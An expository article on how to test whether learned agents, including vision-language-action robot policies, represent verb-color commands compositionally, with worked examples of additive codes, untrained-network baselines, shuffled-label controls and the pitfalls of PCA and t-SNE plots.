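# Testing compositional structure in the internal representations of learned agents

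## What it means for an agent to represent a command compositionally

A language or other system of representation is compositional if the parts of a complex expression, together with the way they combine, determine its meaning. A person who can follow "push the red block" and "lift the blue block" can also follow "lift the red block" without being taught it. Researchers in machine learning and robotics ask whether artificial agents handle commands in a similar way. These agents are neural networks that take in a command and produce movements in a real or simulated body. In between, the network holds only a list of numbers, the activity levels of its units. Whether parts of that list correspond to the words of the command is an empirical question.

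Suppose an agent receives two-word commands made of a verb and a color, such as "push red", which means that it should push the red block. The possible commands form a grid with a row for each verb and a column for each color. The experimenter trains the agent on some combinations and tests it on the others, called held-out combinations. Each word of a held-out combination must appear in training in some other combination, since otherwise a failure would show only that the agent never learned the word. The agent's latent state is the vector of its units' activity while it processes or carries out a command. The commands, and perhaps the latent states, vary along two factors, the verb and the color.

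Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, built an agent of this kind around a robot arm. The arm could grasp a block, move it in one of four directions, or stack it on a block of one of three colors. These eight verbs and the five colors of block to be handled gave 40 combinations. In the densest training set, the model was trained on 32 combinations and tested on the other eight; in sparser sets it was trained on 24 or 16. A short vector linked each sentence to its movement, and the researchers looked for signs of the words in the layout of these vectors.

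### Three claims that one phrase can cover

The claim that an agent represents commands compositionally can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose an agent trained on "push red", "push blue" and "lift red" lifts the blue block the first time it is given the command "lift blue". The behavioral claim is that the agent acts correctly on held-out combinations. The structural claim is that its latent states have parts that correspond to words, so that the states for "push blue" and "lift blue" share something that the states for the red commands lack. The causal claim is that the agent uses those parts to act.

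*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) provides evidence for the behavioral claim. In one experiment, a simulated agent learned to lift objects when the command gave their color ("lift a green object") and to find the same objects by color or shape ("find a pencil"). It then followed "lift" commands with near-perfect accuracy when they used descriptions it had met only with "find". This result shows that the agent can recombine what it has learned, but not how its latent states are arranged.

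Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, criticize the literature for conflating behavior and representation, and they use an example from animal psychology to show why the distinction matters. In one common task, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes. Some researchers took success as proof that the animal grasped the relation "same". Later experiments showed that certain animals were responding to how much variety each set contained, which does not require grasping any relation. A trained network may likewise reach the right answer in a way the experimenter did not anticipate.

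Conversely, an agent's states can have orderly parts even though the agent fails on new combinations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that stores one learned vector per word in a lookup table. The vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" comes out close to the vector for "queen", but nothing in the table enforces this relation. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training could not have shaped its vector, and the relation would not hold. Similarly, an agent could have regularly arranged states for the combinations it trained on and a useless state for the one it did not. McCoy and colleagues offer the missing "queen" as a thought experiment and leave open whether networks more complex than a lookup table behave this way.

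In practice, a network's states can contain information that the network does not use when solving some problems that require it, so the structural claim can hold without the causal one. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and others (2024) on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The researchers trained it on a regression task whose hidden variables recombined from one problem to the next. They could decode these variables from the network's activity, but the network failed on problems outside the range of its training. It generalized to them only after the researchers added a second network that received the decoded variables as explicit input.

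### Systematicity, and the argument from behavior to structure

Many researchers still regard success on new combinations as evidence of internal structure, for a reason that goes back to an argument in the philosophy of mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn start from what they call systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. For example, an English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John.

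Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language by memorizing a phrase book. Each entry can be learned without the rest, so a traveler might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that it is raining. If sentences had no internal parts, all of language would be like that, and understanding one sentence would no more imply understanding another than understanding "rabbit" implies understanding "tree". If sentences have constituents, one would expect systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought, arguing that since people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, the two mental representations must consist of the same parts.

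By the same argument, if the agent correctly lifts the blue block, its latent state would have a part for "lift" and a part for "blue". This is an inference to the best explanation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn base it on the lack of any alternative explanation. For a trained network, there are often alternatives, such as the shortcuts that worry Vegner and colleagues. A grid of verbs and colors is also a weaker test than the example of John and the girl, in which the two phrases swap grammatical positions. In the grid, "blue" is always the second word and always names the block. Hadley (1994), whose taxonomy Vegner and colleagues adopt, uses "weak systematicity" for handling new combinations of words that each stay in a position familiar from training, and "strong systematicity" for handling words in positions where they never appeared during training. Success on held-out cells is therefore evidence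 only of weak systematicity.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also concluded that the activity patterns of a neural network (then called a "connectionist" model) have no constituents unless the network merely serves as hardware for a symbol system. If they were right, we could reject the structural claim for ordinary networks in advance, and there would be little point in measuring anything.

### Parts that one can recover without finding them

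The most relevant reply is *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989), which distinguishes two ways of building a representation out of parts. In concatenative composition, the whole contains a token of each part, as the formula "(P&Q)" contains a "P" and a "Q". Functional composition requires only general, effective and reliable processes for producing the whole from its parts and breaking it down into them again. The parts need not be present in the whole.

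Van Gelder illustrates this with Gödel numbering, which assigns a number to every formula of logic. If the negation sign has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5, the formula "not P" receives 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. The numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5, but factoring the number into primes recovers both as exponents, in the right order. A pattern of activity spread over many units can hold the words of a command in the same way, without any unit or group of units reserved for a particular word. Van Gelder developed the distinction in a 1990 article, where he concluded that connectionist representations can be compositional without being "Classical" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

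Two qualifications apply. First, the 1989 paper explicitly leaves the causal claim open. Connectionists still had to devise network processes that the internal structure of representations causally influences, and they had scarcely begun. Second, "general" has to mean more than working reliably for every command in a small set. With four commands, a four-line table can produce a state for each command and translate each state back into its words without error, but such a table is no more compositional than a phrase book.

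Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, find the same problem with the textbook definition. It requires only that some function lead from the parts to the whole, so even a function that assigns meanings arbitrarily qualifies, as with the idiom "he kicked the bucket". They add the requirement that the function be simple. They write K for the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing, Z for a set of representations and W for the strings of discrete parts that best compress Z, and they define compositionality as the ratio K(Z) / K(Z|W). The ratio is high when the representations are rich (large K(Z)) and yet a short program can rebuild them from the parts (small K(Z|W)). A phrase book scores badly because its "function" is the full list of entries. Compositionality on this definition is a matter of degree, and it can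 be estimated but not computed exactly.

### Four commands in three codes

The table illustrates these distinctions for an agent that knows two verbs, push and lift, and two colors, red and blue. It gives the agent's latent state for each command under three hypothetical codes.

| Command | Additive code | Swapped code | One-hot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| push red | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
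| push blue | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| lift red | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| lift blue | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Interaction | (0, 0) | (0, −2) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

An additive code is a representation in which each state is the sum of one vector per word, plus a constant shared by all commands if necessary. In the first column, the vector for "lift" is (4, 0), the vector for "blue" is (0, 1), and those for "push" and "red" are zero. The zeros are a convenient choice, since adding a vector to both verbs' vectors and subtracting it from both colors' vectors would leave every state unchanged. Only the differences between vectors for words of the same kind are meaningful.

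The swapped code has the same four points as the additive code, so the two look identical on an unlabeled plot, but "lift red" and "lift blue" have changed places. Changing red to blue now raises the second number for "push" and lowers it for "lift". The first number still represents the verb by itself, but the color's contribution depends on the verb.

A conjunctive code gives each combination its own vector, unrelated to the vectors for its words. The one-hot code is an extreme case, with a separate axis for every command. All four states are √2 apart, so "lift blue" is as far from "lift red", which shares a word with it, as from "push red", which shares none.

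The interaction measures how far a code departs from addition. It is the change from red to blue under lift, minus the change from red to blue under push:

interaction = (lift-blue − lift-red) − (push-blue − push-red)

In the additive code, both changes are (0, 1), so the interaction is zero. In the swapped code, the change is (0, −1) under lift and (0, 1) under push, so the interaction is (0, −2). In the one-hot code, the changes are (0, 0, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 0, 0), so the interaction is (1, −1, −1, 1), which has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The swapped code's interaction also has length 2, but this is a coincidence of scale. Doubling all activity in the agent would double the interaction, so its length is meaningful only relative to the spread of the states.

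The interaction is also the error in predicting one state from the other three. If states add up, lift-blue must equal lift-red + push-blue − push-red. For the additive code, this gives (4, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0) = (4, 1), which is correct. For the swapped code, it gives (4, 2), but the actual state is (4, 0). The error, actual minus predicted, is (0, −2), which equals the interaction. In a larger grid, each combination of a pair of verbs and a pair of colors has its own interaction, and all of these are zero in an additive code. An additive code for eight verbs and five colors therefore needs only 12 independent vectors (one baseline, seven differences between verbs and four between colors), while a phrase book needs 40, one for each command.

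The additive code in the table looks concatenative because the first number encodes the verb and the second the color. An additive code can also mix the two. If the agent's two units instead carry the sum and the difference of the original numbers, "push red" stays at (0, 0), "push blue" becomes (1, −1), "lift red" becomes (4, 4) and "lift blue" becomes (5, 3). Neither unit now stands for a word, but half the sum of the two activities gives the verb and half their difference gives the color. The interaction is still zero, since changing red to blue adds (1, −1) under both verbs. This is van Gelder's functional composition in its simplest form, and it is why researchers look for directions in the state space and do not expect to find a unit for "blue".

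### Why most tests assume addition

Addition is only one way to compose, although much of the literature builds it into the definition. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (2023), for example, defines a vector as compositional if it can be regarded as the sum of a small set of components. McCoy and colleagues give a case where "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. They also point out that addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" receive the same vector. This is not a problem for a command such as "push red", because no word can serve as both its verb and its color. But if each word has a single vector, "put green on blue", one of the robot arm's stacking commands, gets the same vector as "put blue on green". Vijayaraghavan and colleagues avoid this in their grid by treating "put on blue" as a verb and "green"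 as its color.

Other functions can be used. McCoy and colleagues multiply a vector for each word with a vector for its position before summing, and *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) searches a chosen family of functions for the one that fits best. Addition has the practical advantage that it can fail. With 12 free vectors for 40 states, most arrangements of states will not fit, whereas a sufficiently flexible function fits any arrangement, including the phrase book. However, a nonzero interaction is evidence only against addition, not against composition in general. In the swapped code, for example, let push be +1 and lift −1, and let blue be +1 and red −1. The second number of each state is then 1 when the product of the two is positive and 0 when it is negative, so a short rule based on multiplication builds the states from their words.

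## Collecting the states and choosing what to compare them with

In the table of codes, each command had a single vector. A trained agent produces a different vector at every layer, at every time step and in every scene where it carries out the command. Experimenters have to select from these vectors, and often average them, before running any test. A poor selection can make a conjunctive agent look compositional, or hide the structure of a compositional one.

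### Which part of the agent to record

Most agents that follow commands have an instruction encoder, which turns the words into numbers, and an action module, which produces the movement. In older agents, a recurrent network often links the two, and its state changes at every time step. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by further training a language model that also accepts images, so that it outputs motor commands.

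States close to the text keep the structure of the sentence. If the encoder looks up a vector for each word and concatenates the two vectors, changing red to blue changes the same entries by the same amounts under both verbs, so the interaction is zero before the agent has learned anything. An additive code at this point reflects the input format. The structural claim depends on whether the code persists in the parts of the agent that determine movement.

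Even there, the words may be present but have little influence. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five VLAs, mostly in simulation. A simple classifier applied to the late layers could identify the kind of prompt a model had received (correct, empty or negated, for example) with over 99% accuracy. Yet one of the models, π0.5, completed its task in 96.7% of 30 episodes when prompted not to.

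Where one records within a layer also matters. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and one can record either the total or the addition. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction to SmolVLA, a small VLA, with filler words and copied in the activity that the true instruction had produced. The robot completed the intended task in 44 of 50 episodes when they copied the running total, but in none when they copied only what the feed-forward parts of early layers had added. Anyone who recorded only those additions would have concluded that the early layers held no trace of the instruction.

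Results also vary with depth. On the language side of π0.5, a classifier identified the goal of the task with 56.4% accuracy at the first layer, 76.4% at layer 13 and 68.9% at the last. In GR00T N1.7, another VLA, the action module has access to the instruction only at every fourth layer. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to this model and found that the effects were concentrated in the early layers with this access. Reporting a score for every layer is therefore safer. An experimenter who reports only one layer should choose it on separate data, because the best of 30 scores will look good partly by chance.

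At the output end, distinctions between words can disappear. Many VLAs express movement as a sequence of discrete symbols, called action tokens, and developers usually design or train the tokenizer (the component that converts movements into tokens) only to reproduce the movement accurately. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify the verb of the instruction from these tokens, using 27,271 episodes of a real robot arm and 17 verbs. From the raw trajectory, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 53.0, a score out of 100 that gives every verb equal weight. From the tokens of three standard tokenizers, it reached 43.1, 34.8 and 34.8, and scores generally fell as compression increased.

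Li and colleagues then trained a tokenizer whose codes also had to let a frozen language model generate the instruction. Its macro-F1 was 39.1, against 37.3 for an otherwise identical tokenizer, and policies trained with it succeeded in 71.9% of simulated trials instead of 42.7%. These results do not establish that the better-organized codes caused the higher success rate. A verb may be absent from the action tokens because of the tokenizer, so its absence is weak evidence about the layers before the tokenizer.

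### When to record, and in which scenes

A recurrent state recorded after the word "push" cannot contain the color, because the agent has not received it yet. A state recorded late in the movement is hard to interpret because the scene has changed. Li and colleagues estimated that the first and last camera frames of an episode carry 1.48 bits of information about the verb, more than the 1.26 bits in the motion. Once a drawer is open, the image reveals the verb, so a state that only registers the image will appear to encode "open".

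The cleanest time to record the network's state is after the full command and before any movement, with the same scene for all commands, so that only the words differ between recordings. Some evidence suggests that this moment is also informative. Grant and colleagues switched off features of the network's activity during all or part of each episode in GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of the model above. Switching them off in the early part reduced success by 29.7 percentage points, nearly as much as switching them off throughout (30.5), while switching them off in the middle or late part reduced it by about 14 points.

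One scene is not enough, because the agent may respond to a block's position rather than its color. If the red block is always on the left, a state for "red" and a state for "left" are indistinguishable. This confound occurs in practice, because VLAs are often trained on demonstrations in which each object has its usual place. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's action module during one task and fed the recording into it during another. In simulation, the robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests on a physical arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

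The recorded states therefore encoded a location, possibly along with other information. The location may have been relative to the rest of the scene, and the effect in simulation was much weaker in SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 (52.1% and 57.0%). The remedy is to vary each block's position independently of its color and of the verb.

### Unequal numbers of each combination

The same problem arises between the two words of the command. Suppose an agent's states encode only the verb, as 0 for "push" and 4 for "lift". The experimenter records nine episodes each of "push red" and "lift blue" but only one each of "push blue" and "lift red". The average over the red episodes is (9 × 0 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 0.4, and the average over the blue ones is (1 × 0 + 9 × 4) / 10 = 3.6. Color appears to have a large effect on the states, although it has none. A classifier that predicts "red" for 0 and "blue" for 4 would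 be right for 18 of the 20 episodes.

With equal numbers in every cell, both averages would be 2. When the data are already fixed, a regression that estimates the effects of verb and color together can separate them, unless every "push" is red and every "lift" is blue. Natural datasets are rarely balanced. In the one that Li and colleagues used, "move" and "put" account for 65% of the episodes. Plain accuracy can then hide failures on rare verbs. Their improved tokenizer matched the raw trajectory on accuracy (58.7% against 58.0%) but was almost 14 points behind on macro-F1.

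Leaving a cell empty is worse than filling it with only a few samples. If the experimenter omits "lift blue" because the agent never trained on it, three states remain. An additive code for this grid has three free vectors, so it fits those states perfectly whatever they are. The experimenter can still give the agent the omitted command and record the resulting state, which completes the grid for analysis.

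### What averaging removes

Averaging over scenes gives a better estimate of the typical state for a command, but it discards the variation around it. In the additive code, for example, "push red" is at (0, 0) and "push blue" is at (0, 1). If the position of the block adds −1, 0 or 1 to the second number, that number becomes −1, 0 or 1 for "push red" and 0, 1 or 2 for "push blue". The averages are still 0 and 1, so a plot of averages shows two well-separated points. But in a single episode, a value of 0 or 1 could come from either color. Whether the agent can tell the colors apart along this axis depends on the individual states, so the experimenter should plot or test those.

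Averaging within a single state raises a similar issue. π0.5 plans 50 successive movements at once and holds a separate vector for each. Grant and colleagues passed these vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activity as a combination of a few learned features and then reconstructs it, and replaced the originals with the reconstructions while the robot was working. When they reconstructed each vector separately, the robot succeeded in 81% of episodes, compared with 90% without any replacement. When they averaged the 50 vectors and copied the result to every position, it succeeded in 3%. The reconstruction was good by the usual statistical measure, with an R² above 0.95, but the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from grasping it or finishing the task.

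This finding does not hold across all five VLAs, although Wulff and Cangelosi cite it as general. Averaging also reduced success from 80% to 7% on OpenVLA-OFT, but it made little difference on SmolVLA (67% and 66%) or GR00T N1.5 (80% and 83%), and success rose from 51% to 80% on X-VLA. The loss on OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when Grant and colleagues inserted the reconstruction using a method that preserves the part of the original activity the autoencoder does not capture.

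Averaging can also work in one part of a model and fail in another. On X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the researchers replaced the instruction with filler and added back the difference that the true instruction made to the language states. With a separate difference for each word position, X-VLA completed the intended task in 50 of 90 episodes and GR00T in 93 of 100. With one average difference, they completed it in only 14 of 90 and 24 of 100. π0.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its movements required separate vectors, but a single averaged direction on the language side restored the task in 113 of 150 episodes. Averaging therefore needs to be checked for each model and each part of it.

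Summary measures can lose information in the same way. Wulff and Cangelosi reversed directional words in GR00T N1.7's instructions, for instance changing "left" to "right". The estimated effects on the model's predicted movements were among the largest of any change to the instructions, but a measure of the overall arrangement of its states hardly changed.

### The raw input and the untrained network

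Even if the experimenter avoids all of these problems and finds a nearly additive code in the action module, the agent may not have learned it. The simplest check is to run the same analysis on the raw input. If the text encoding scores just as high, the network may only have preserved structure that was already in the input. The raw trajectory served a similar purpose for Li and colleagues, showing how much verb information there was to lose.

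Besides the raw input, the baselines need to include the states of an untrained network of the same architecture, because a network transforms its input even before training. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) give the theoretical reason in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, as a step in a larger theory of how networks with fixed features generalize. They measure the similarity of two vectors by their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. In their Definition 3.1, a representation is "compositionally structured" if the similarity between any two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share.

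In the grid of commands, the components are the words. Let the input have one unit each for push, lift, red and blue, so that "push red" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and "push blue" is (1, 0, 0, 1). The inner product of two commands is then the number of words they share, which is 2 for a command with itself and 1 or 0 for two different commands. The input therefore satisfies the definition.

Proposition 4.1 concerns a network with random weights that receives such an input. As the number of units in each layer goes to infinity, the network's states become compositionally structured as well. The argument is easiest to follow with weights drawn from a normal distribution:

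1. Each unit in the first layer computes a random weighted sum of the input and passes it through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. The similarity of two states is the average, over all units, of the product of the unit's two activities. With infinitely many units, this average equals its expected value, so the particular draw of weights no longer matters.
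3. The expected value depends only on how the two weighted sums vary together. Their joint distribution is normal with mean zero, so two variances and a covariance determine it completely. The variances depend on the inner product of each input with itself, and the covariance on the inner product of the two inputs.
4. By assumption, the inner product of an input with itself is the same for every command, and that of two different inputs depends only on how many words they share. The similarity of the two states can therefore depend on nothing else.
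5. The first layer's states thus satisfy the definition, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

For ReLU without additional constants, if two inputs have similarity c, scaled so that identical inputs score 1, their similarity one layer later is exactly [√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) × c] / π. The table shows the results of this formula for the four commands. The last row gives the additive R², the share of the variance between states that a sum of word vectors accounts for.

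| Words in common | Input | One random layer | Three random layers | One-hot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Additive R² | 100% | 93% | 86% | 67% |

An untrained network achieves an additive R² of 93%, which would look like strong evidence of a compositional code. The same score in a trained agent would therefore not be evidence that the agent acquired the structure through training.

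The one-hot column shows that the definition is broader than its name suggests, since even four equidistant states satisfy it. If s₂, s₁ and s₀ are the similarities for two, one and no words in common, the squared length of the interaction is 4(s₂ − 2s₁ + s₀). This is zero in the input column and positive in the other three. The proposition guarantees that a random network treats all words alike, but not that each state is a sum of separate contributions from its words.

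The table also shows why the untrained network must have the same depth as the agent. Each random layer makes the code more conjunctive, and Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that an infinitely deep ReLU network encodes only the full combination. Comparing an agent's third layer with an untrained network's first layer would therefore understate the effect of training.

The proposition does not give the baseline score for a real agent, because its layers are finite and its inputs rarely satisfy the definition exactly. In a pretrained word encoding, for example, "red" may be closer to "orange" than to "blue". The experimenter therefore has to measure the baseline by running the untrained network. For a VLA, randomizing all the weights removes what the model learned from text and images as well as what it learned from robots, so it is also useful to compare it with the language model before any robot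 training.

### Shuffled labels and repeated training

Shuffling the labels shows what score the method would give if the labels had nothing to do with the states. Grant and colleagues, for example, compared how two layers of π0.5's action module arrange the same samples and found a similarity of 0.79, where identical arrangements score 1. When they shuffled the samples in one layer so that the pairs no longer matched, the similarity was 0.02. When a test changes a state, the equivalent control is a random change of the same size. On the physical arm, activity recorded from another task made the robot perform that task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the pair reversed. Random activity of equal magnitude did so in 0 of 25 trials and 1 of 23.

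The comparison depends on how the labels are shuffled. Suppose there are ten recordings of each of the four commands, and the agent uses a one-hot code. If the experimenter shuffles the color labels across all 40 recordings, a classifier will do far better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, simply because recordings of the same command resemble each other. The difference is therefore not evidence that the agent represents color. The stricter procedure shuffles labels between whole commands, so that all recordings of a command keep the same label.

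Four commands can be divided into two pairs in only three ways: by verb, by color, or diagonally, with "push red" and "lift blue" in one pair. A one-hot code separates all three divisions equally well. In the swapped code, the second number separates the diagonal pairs perfectly (0 for one pair, 1 for the other), while no straight line separates the colors. Relabeling therefore shows that color has no special status in either code. But with only three possible divisions, color would rank first a third of the time by chance, so a grid this small cannot give a statistically convincing result. A grid of eight verbs and five colors allows far more relabelings.

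Finally, a result from a single trained agent may depend on its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. The usual remedy is to train several agents that differ only in the random seed and score each one separately. Averaging their states would be a mistake, because each agent can arrange its axes differently. If one agent places "push" at 0 and "lift" at 4, and another places them at 0 and −4, both verbs average to 0. The number of agents also limits how far a conclusion extends, because more recordings from one agent do not show whether other agents would give the same result.

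When Lippl and Stachenfeld tested their theory on networks that classify images, they also randomly reassigned which image category played which role in each of ten repetitions. They did this because some categories resemble each other more than others do, which could favor certain combinations. With colored blocks, the equivalent is to change which colors the agent learns with which verbs, so that the result does not depend on red looking like orange.

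## Projecting the states onto a few axes

Four states with two numbers each can be plotted directly, but a real agent's latent state can have hundreds or thousands of numbers. To see how the states for different commands are arranged, researchers often project them onto two or three axes and label each point with the words of its command. A neat grid on such a plot suggests a compositional code, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers found the axes and what the projection leaves out.

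### How PCA finds its axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects states onto the directions along which they vary most. Here we work through the steps for the additive code from the first section, with "push red" at (0, 0), "push blue" at (0, 1), "lift red" at (4, 0) and "lift blue" at (4, 1).

1. Center the states by subtracting their average, (2, 0.5). This gives (−2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5).
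2. Form the covariance matrix. For every pair of units, multiply their two centered activities in each state and average the products over all states. Pairing a unit with itself gives its variance, which is 4 for the first unit and 0.25 for the second. The products of the two different units are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so their covariance is zero.
3. Take the leading directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the states have the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to all earlier ones. Mathematically, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix (the directions that it stretches without turning), and the variance along each is the eigenvalue. Here the first component is the verb axis, with variance 4, and the second is the color axis, with variance 0.25.
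4. Plot each state's position along the first two or three components, and report their share of the total variance.

PCA does not use the labels, which the experimenter adds to the plot afterwards. The result also does not depend on whether single units stand for words. When the units of this code instead carry the sum and the difference of the two numbers, PCA finds the same two components, with the same shares of the variance.

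### What an additive code should look like

In that example, each component matched one factor. To see when this happens, write the state for verb v and color c as m + a_v + b_c. Here m is the average of all states, a_v is the verb's deviation from it and b_c is the color's. The deviations of the verbs sum to zero, and so do those of the colors. After centering, the state is a_v + b_c, and the covariance matrix is the average of (a_v + b_c)(a_v + b_c)ᵀ over the grid. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a matrix with one entry per pair of units. Multiplying out gives four terms:

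a_v a_vᵀ + b_c b_cᵀ + a_v b_cᵀ + b_c a_vᵀ

On a balanced grid, every verb occurs equally often with every color. The average of a_v b_cᵀ is then the average verb deviation times the average color deviation, which is zero, and the same holds for the last term. What remains is one part per factor:

covariance = (average of a_v a_vᵀ over verbs) + (average of b_c b_cᵀ over colors)

If the verbs vary only in directions orthogonal to those in which the colors vary, the color part contributes nothing along a verb direction. The principal components of each part are then also principal components of the whole, and each belongs to one factor. If a verb direction and a color direction have equal variance, however, PCA can return any mixture of the two.

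If the directions are not at right angles, the components mix the factors. Suppose "lift" adds (2, 1) and "blue" adds (1, 2), so that the states are (0, 0) for "push red", (1, 2) for "push blue", (2, 1) for "lift red" and (3, 3) for "lift blue". The interaction is zero, so the code is additive. But the first component is the diagonal (1, 1), which carries 90% of the variance and puts "push blue" and "lift red" at the same point. The second component separates those two but puts "push red" and "lift blue" at the same point, so neither component is a verb axis or a color axis.

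A repeated arrangement is a better sign of an additive code. Projection preserves addition, so the verbs in such a code form the same figure for each color on any axes, shifted but not rotated or stretched. With two verbs and two colors, the points form a parallelogram (a thin rhombus in the last example). With eight verbs and five colors, they form five copies of the same eight-point figure.

This sign is better for refuting an additive code than for confirming one. If the copies clearly differ by more than the noise in the recordings, the code is not additive. If they match, the code may still depart from addition in directions that the plot omits. The plot usually omits many directions, since a full picture of eight verbs and five colors could require 11 components, one for each independent difference between words.

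### A missing color and a false square

Both kinds of error already occur in the four-command codes. In the additive code, the first component carries 4 / 4.25 = 16/17 of the variance, or 94%, but contains no information about color. An experimenter who plotted only this axis could report that it accounts for nearly all the variance and conclude that the agent ignores color. Yet the agent's next layer can give color as much influence as the verb simply by multiplying the second number by four. Plotting two axes out of several hundred carries the same risk.

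The swapped code has the same four points and therefore the same components. It departs from addition only along the axis with the remaining 6%, so it is indistinguishable from the additive code on the first component.

The one-hot code leads to the opposite error. Its four equidistant states are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Their variance is equal in every direction of the three-dimensional space they occupy, so any three perpendicular directions in that space can serve as the principal components. The table gives the states' positions along one such set.

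| Command | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| push red | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| push blue | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| lift red | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| lift blue | −½ | −½ | ½ |

A lookup table that treats the four commands as unrelated looks like a textbook additive code when plotted on its first two axes. The commands form a perfect square, with "push" on the right, "lift" on the left, red at the top and blue at the bottom. The third axis holds the interaction, which groups "push red" with "lift blue". The square is exactly the additive part of the code, so its share of the variance, two thirds, matches the additive R² of 67% found in the previous section.

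Comparing distances on the plot with those in the full state space reveals the error. On the plot, "push red" is √2 times as far from "lift blue" as from "push blue", but in the full space it is equally far from both. Plotting the third component would also reveal the error.

Because the variances are exactly tied, PCA might not return this particular view, but a little extra variance along the verb and color axes is enough to produce it. In the untrained network with one random layer, verb and color each account for about 47% of the variance between states and the interaction for 7%, based on the similarities in the previous section's table. PCA would therefore produce a square before the network had learned anything.

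A larger grid offers some protection. A one-hot code for 40 commands varies equally in 39 directions, of which verbs and colors account for only 11, and two arbitrary directions are unlikely to show a regular pattern. The protection disappears if the experimenter uses the labels to choose the directions. Even a one-hot code contains directions that sort all 40 commands perfectly by verb and others that do so by color, so plotting one of each produces a perfect eight-by-five grid.

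### Why t-SNE and UMAP cannot show parallel shifts reliably

Two other common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, place the states on a page so that those close together in the full space stay close together. They do not project the states onto directions.

For each state, t-SNE uses a bell curve to turn the distances to all other states into probabilities, so that near neighbors get almost all the probability. It does the same for the points on the page, but with a heavier-tailed curve, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. UMAP links each state to its nearest neighbors, with stronger links for closer ones, and then arranges the points on the page by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart.

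The equal steps that define an additive code often span long distances, and these methods give long distances very little weight. In the additive code, "push red" is at distance 1 from "push blue", 4 from "lift red" and √17 ≈ 4.12 from "lift blue". With a bell curve of width 1, t-SNE assigns these neighbors probabilities of 99.91%, 0.06% and 0.03%. If the layout exchanged "lift red" and "lift blue", turning the additive code into the swapped one, it would match these probabilities almost as well.

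The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no fixed meaning, and the gaps between groups need not be proportional to the real distances. Whether shifts look parallel or crossed on the plot is therefore weak evidence about whether the code is additive. Both methods are more useful for showing groups, including some that the first components of PCA miss.

### Equally reliable features with unequal variance

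The additive code gave the verb 16 times as much variance as the color because its numbers were chosen that way. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found in controlled experiments that trained networks can develop similar imbalances. Small networks were trained to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, including on lists absent from training.

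The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, where the network needs only a linear readout for either feature. They regressed the activity of all units on each feature's value and measured the share of the variance it predicted. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

On a plot of the first two components, the states formed two clusters according to the easy feature. The hard feature made no visible difference there, but it appeared on the third component. When the network had to learn two, three or four easy features, the hard one appeared on the fourth, fifth or sixth component, respectively. With t-SNE, the hard feature was clearly visible when the network learned one easy feature but difficult to make out when it learned four. When Lampinen and colleagues kept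 only the first two components of the network's states, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature and fell to chance on the hard one. This may help to explain why simplified models can fail on new inputs.

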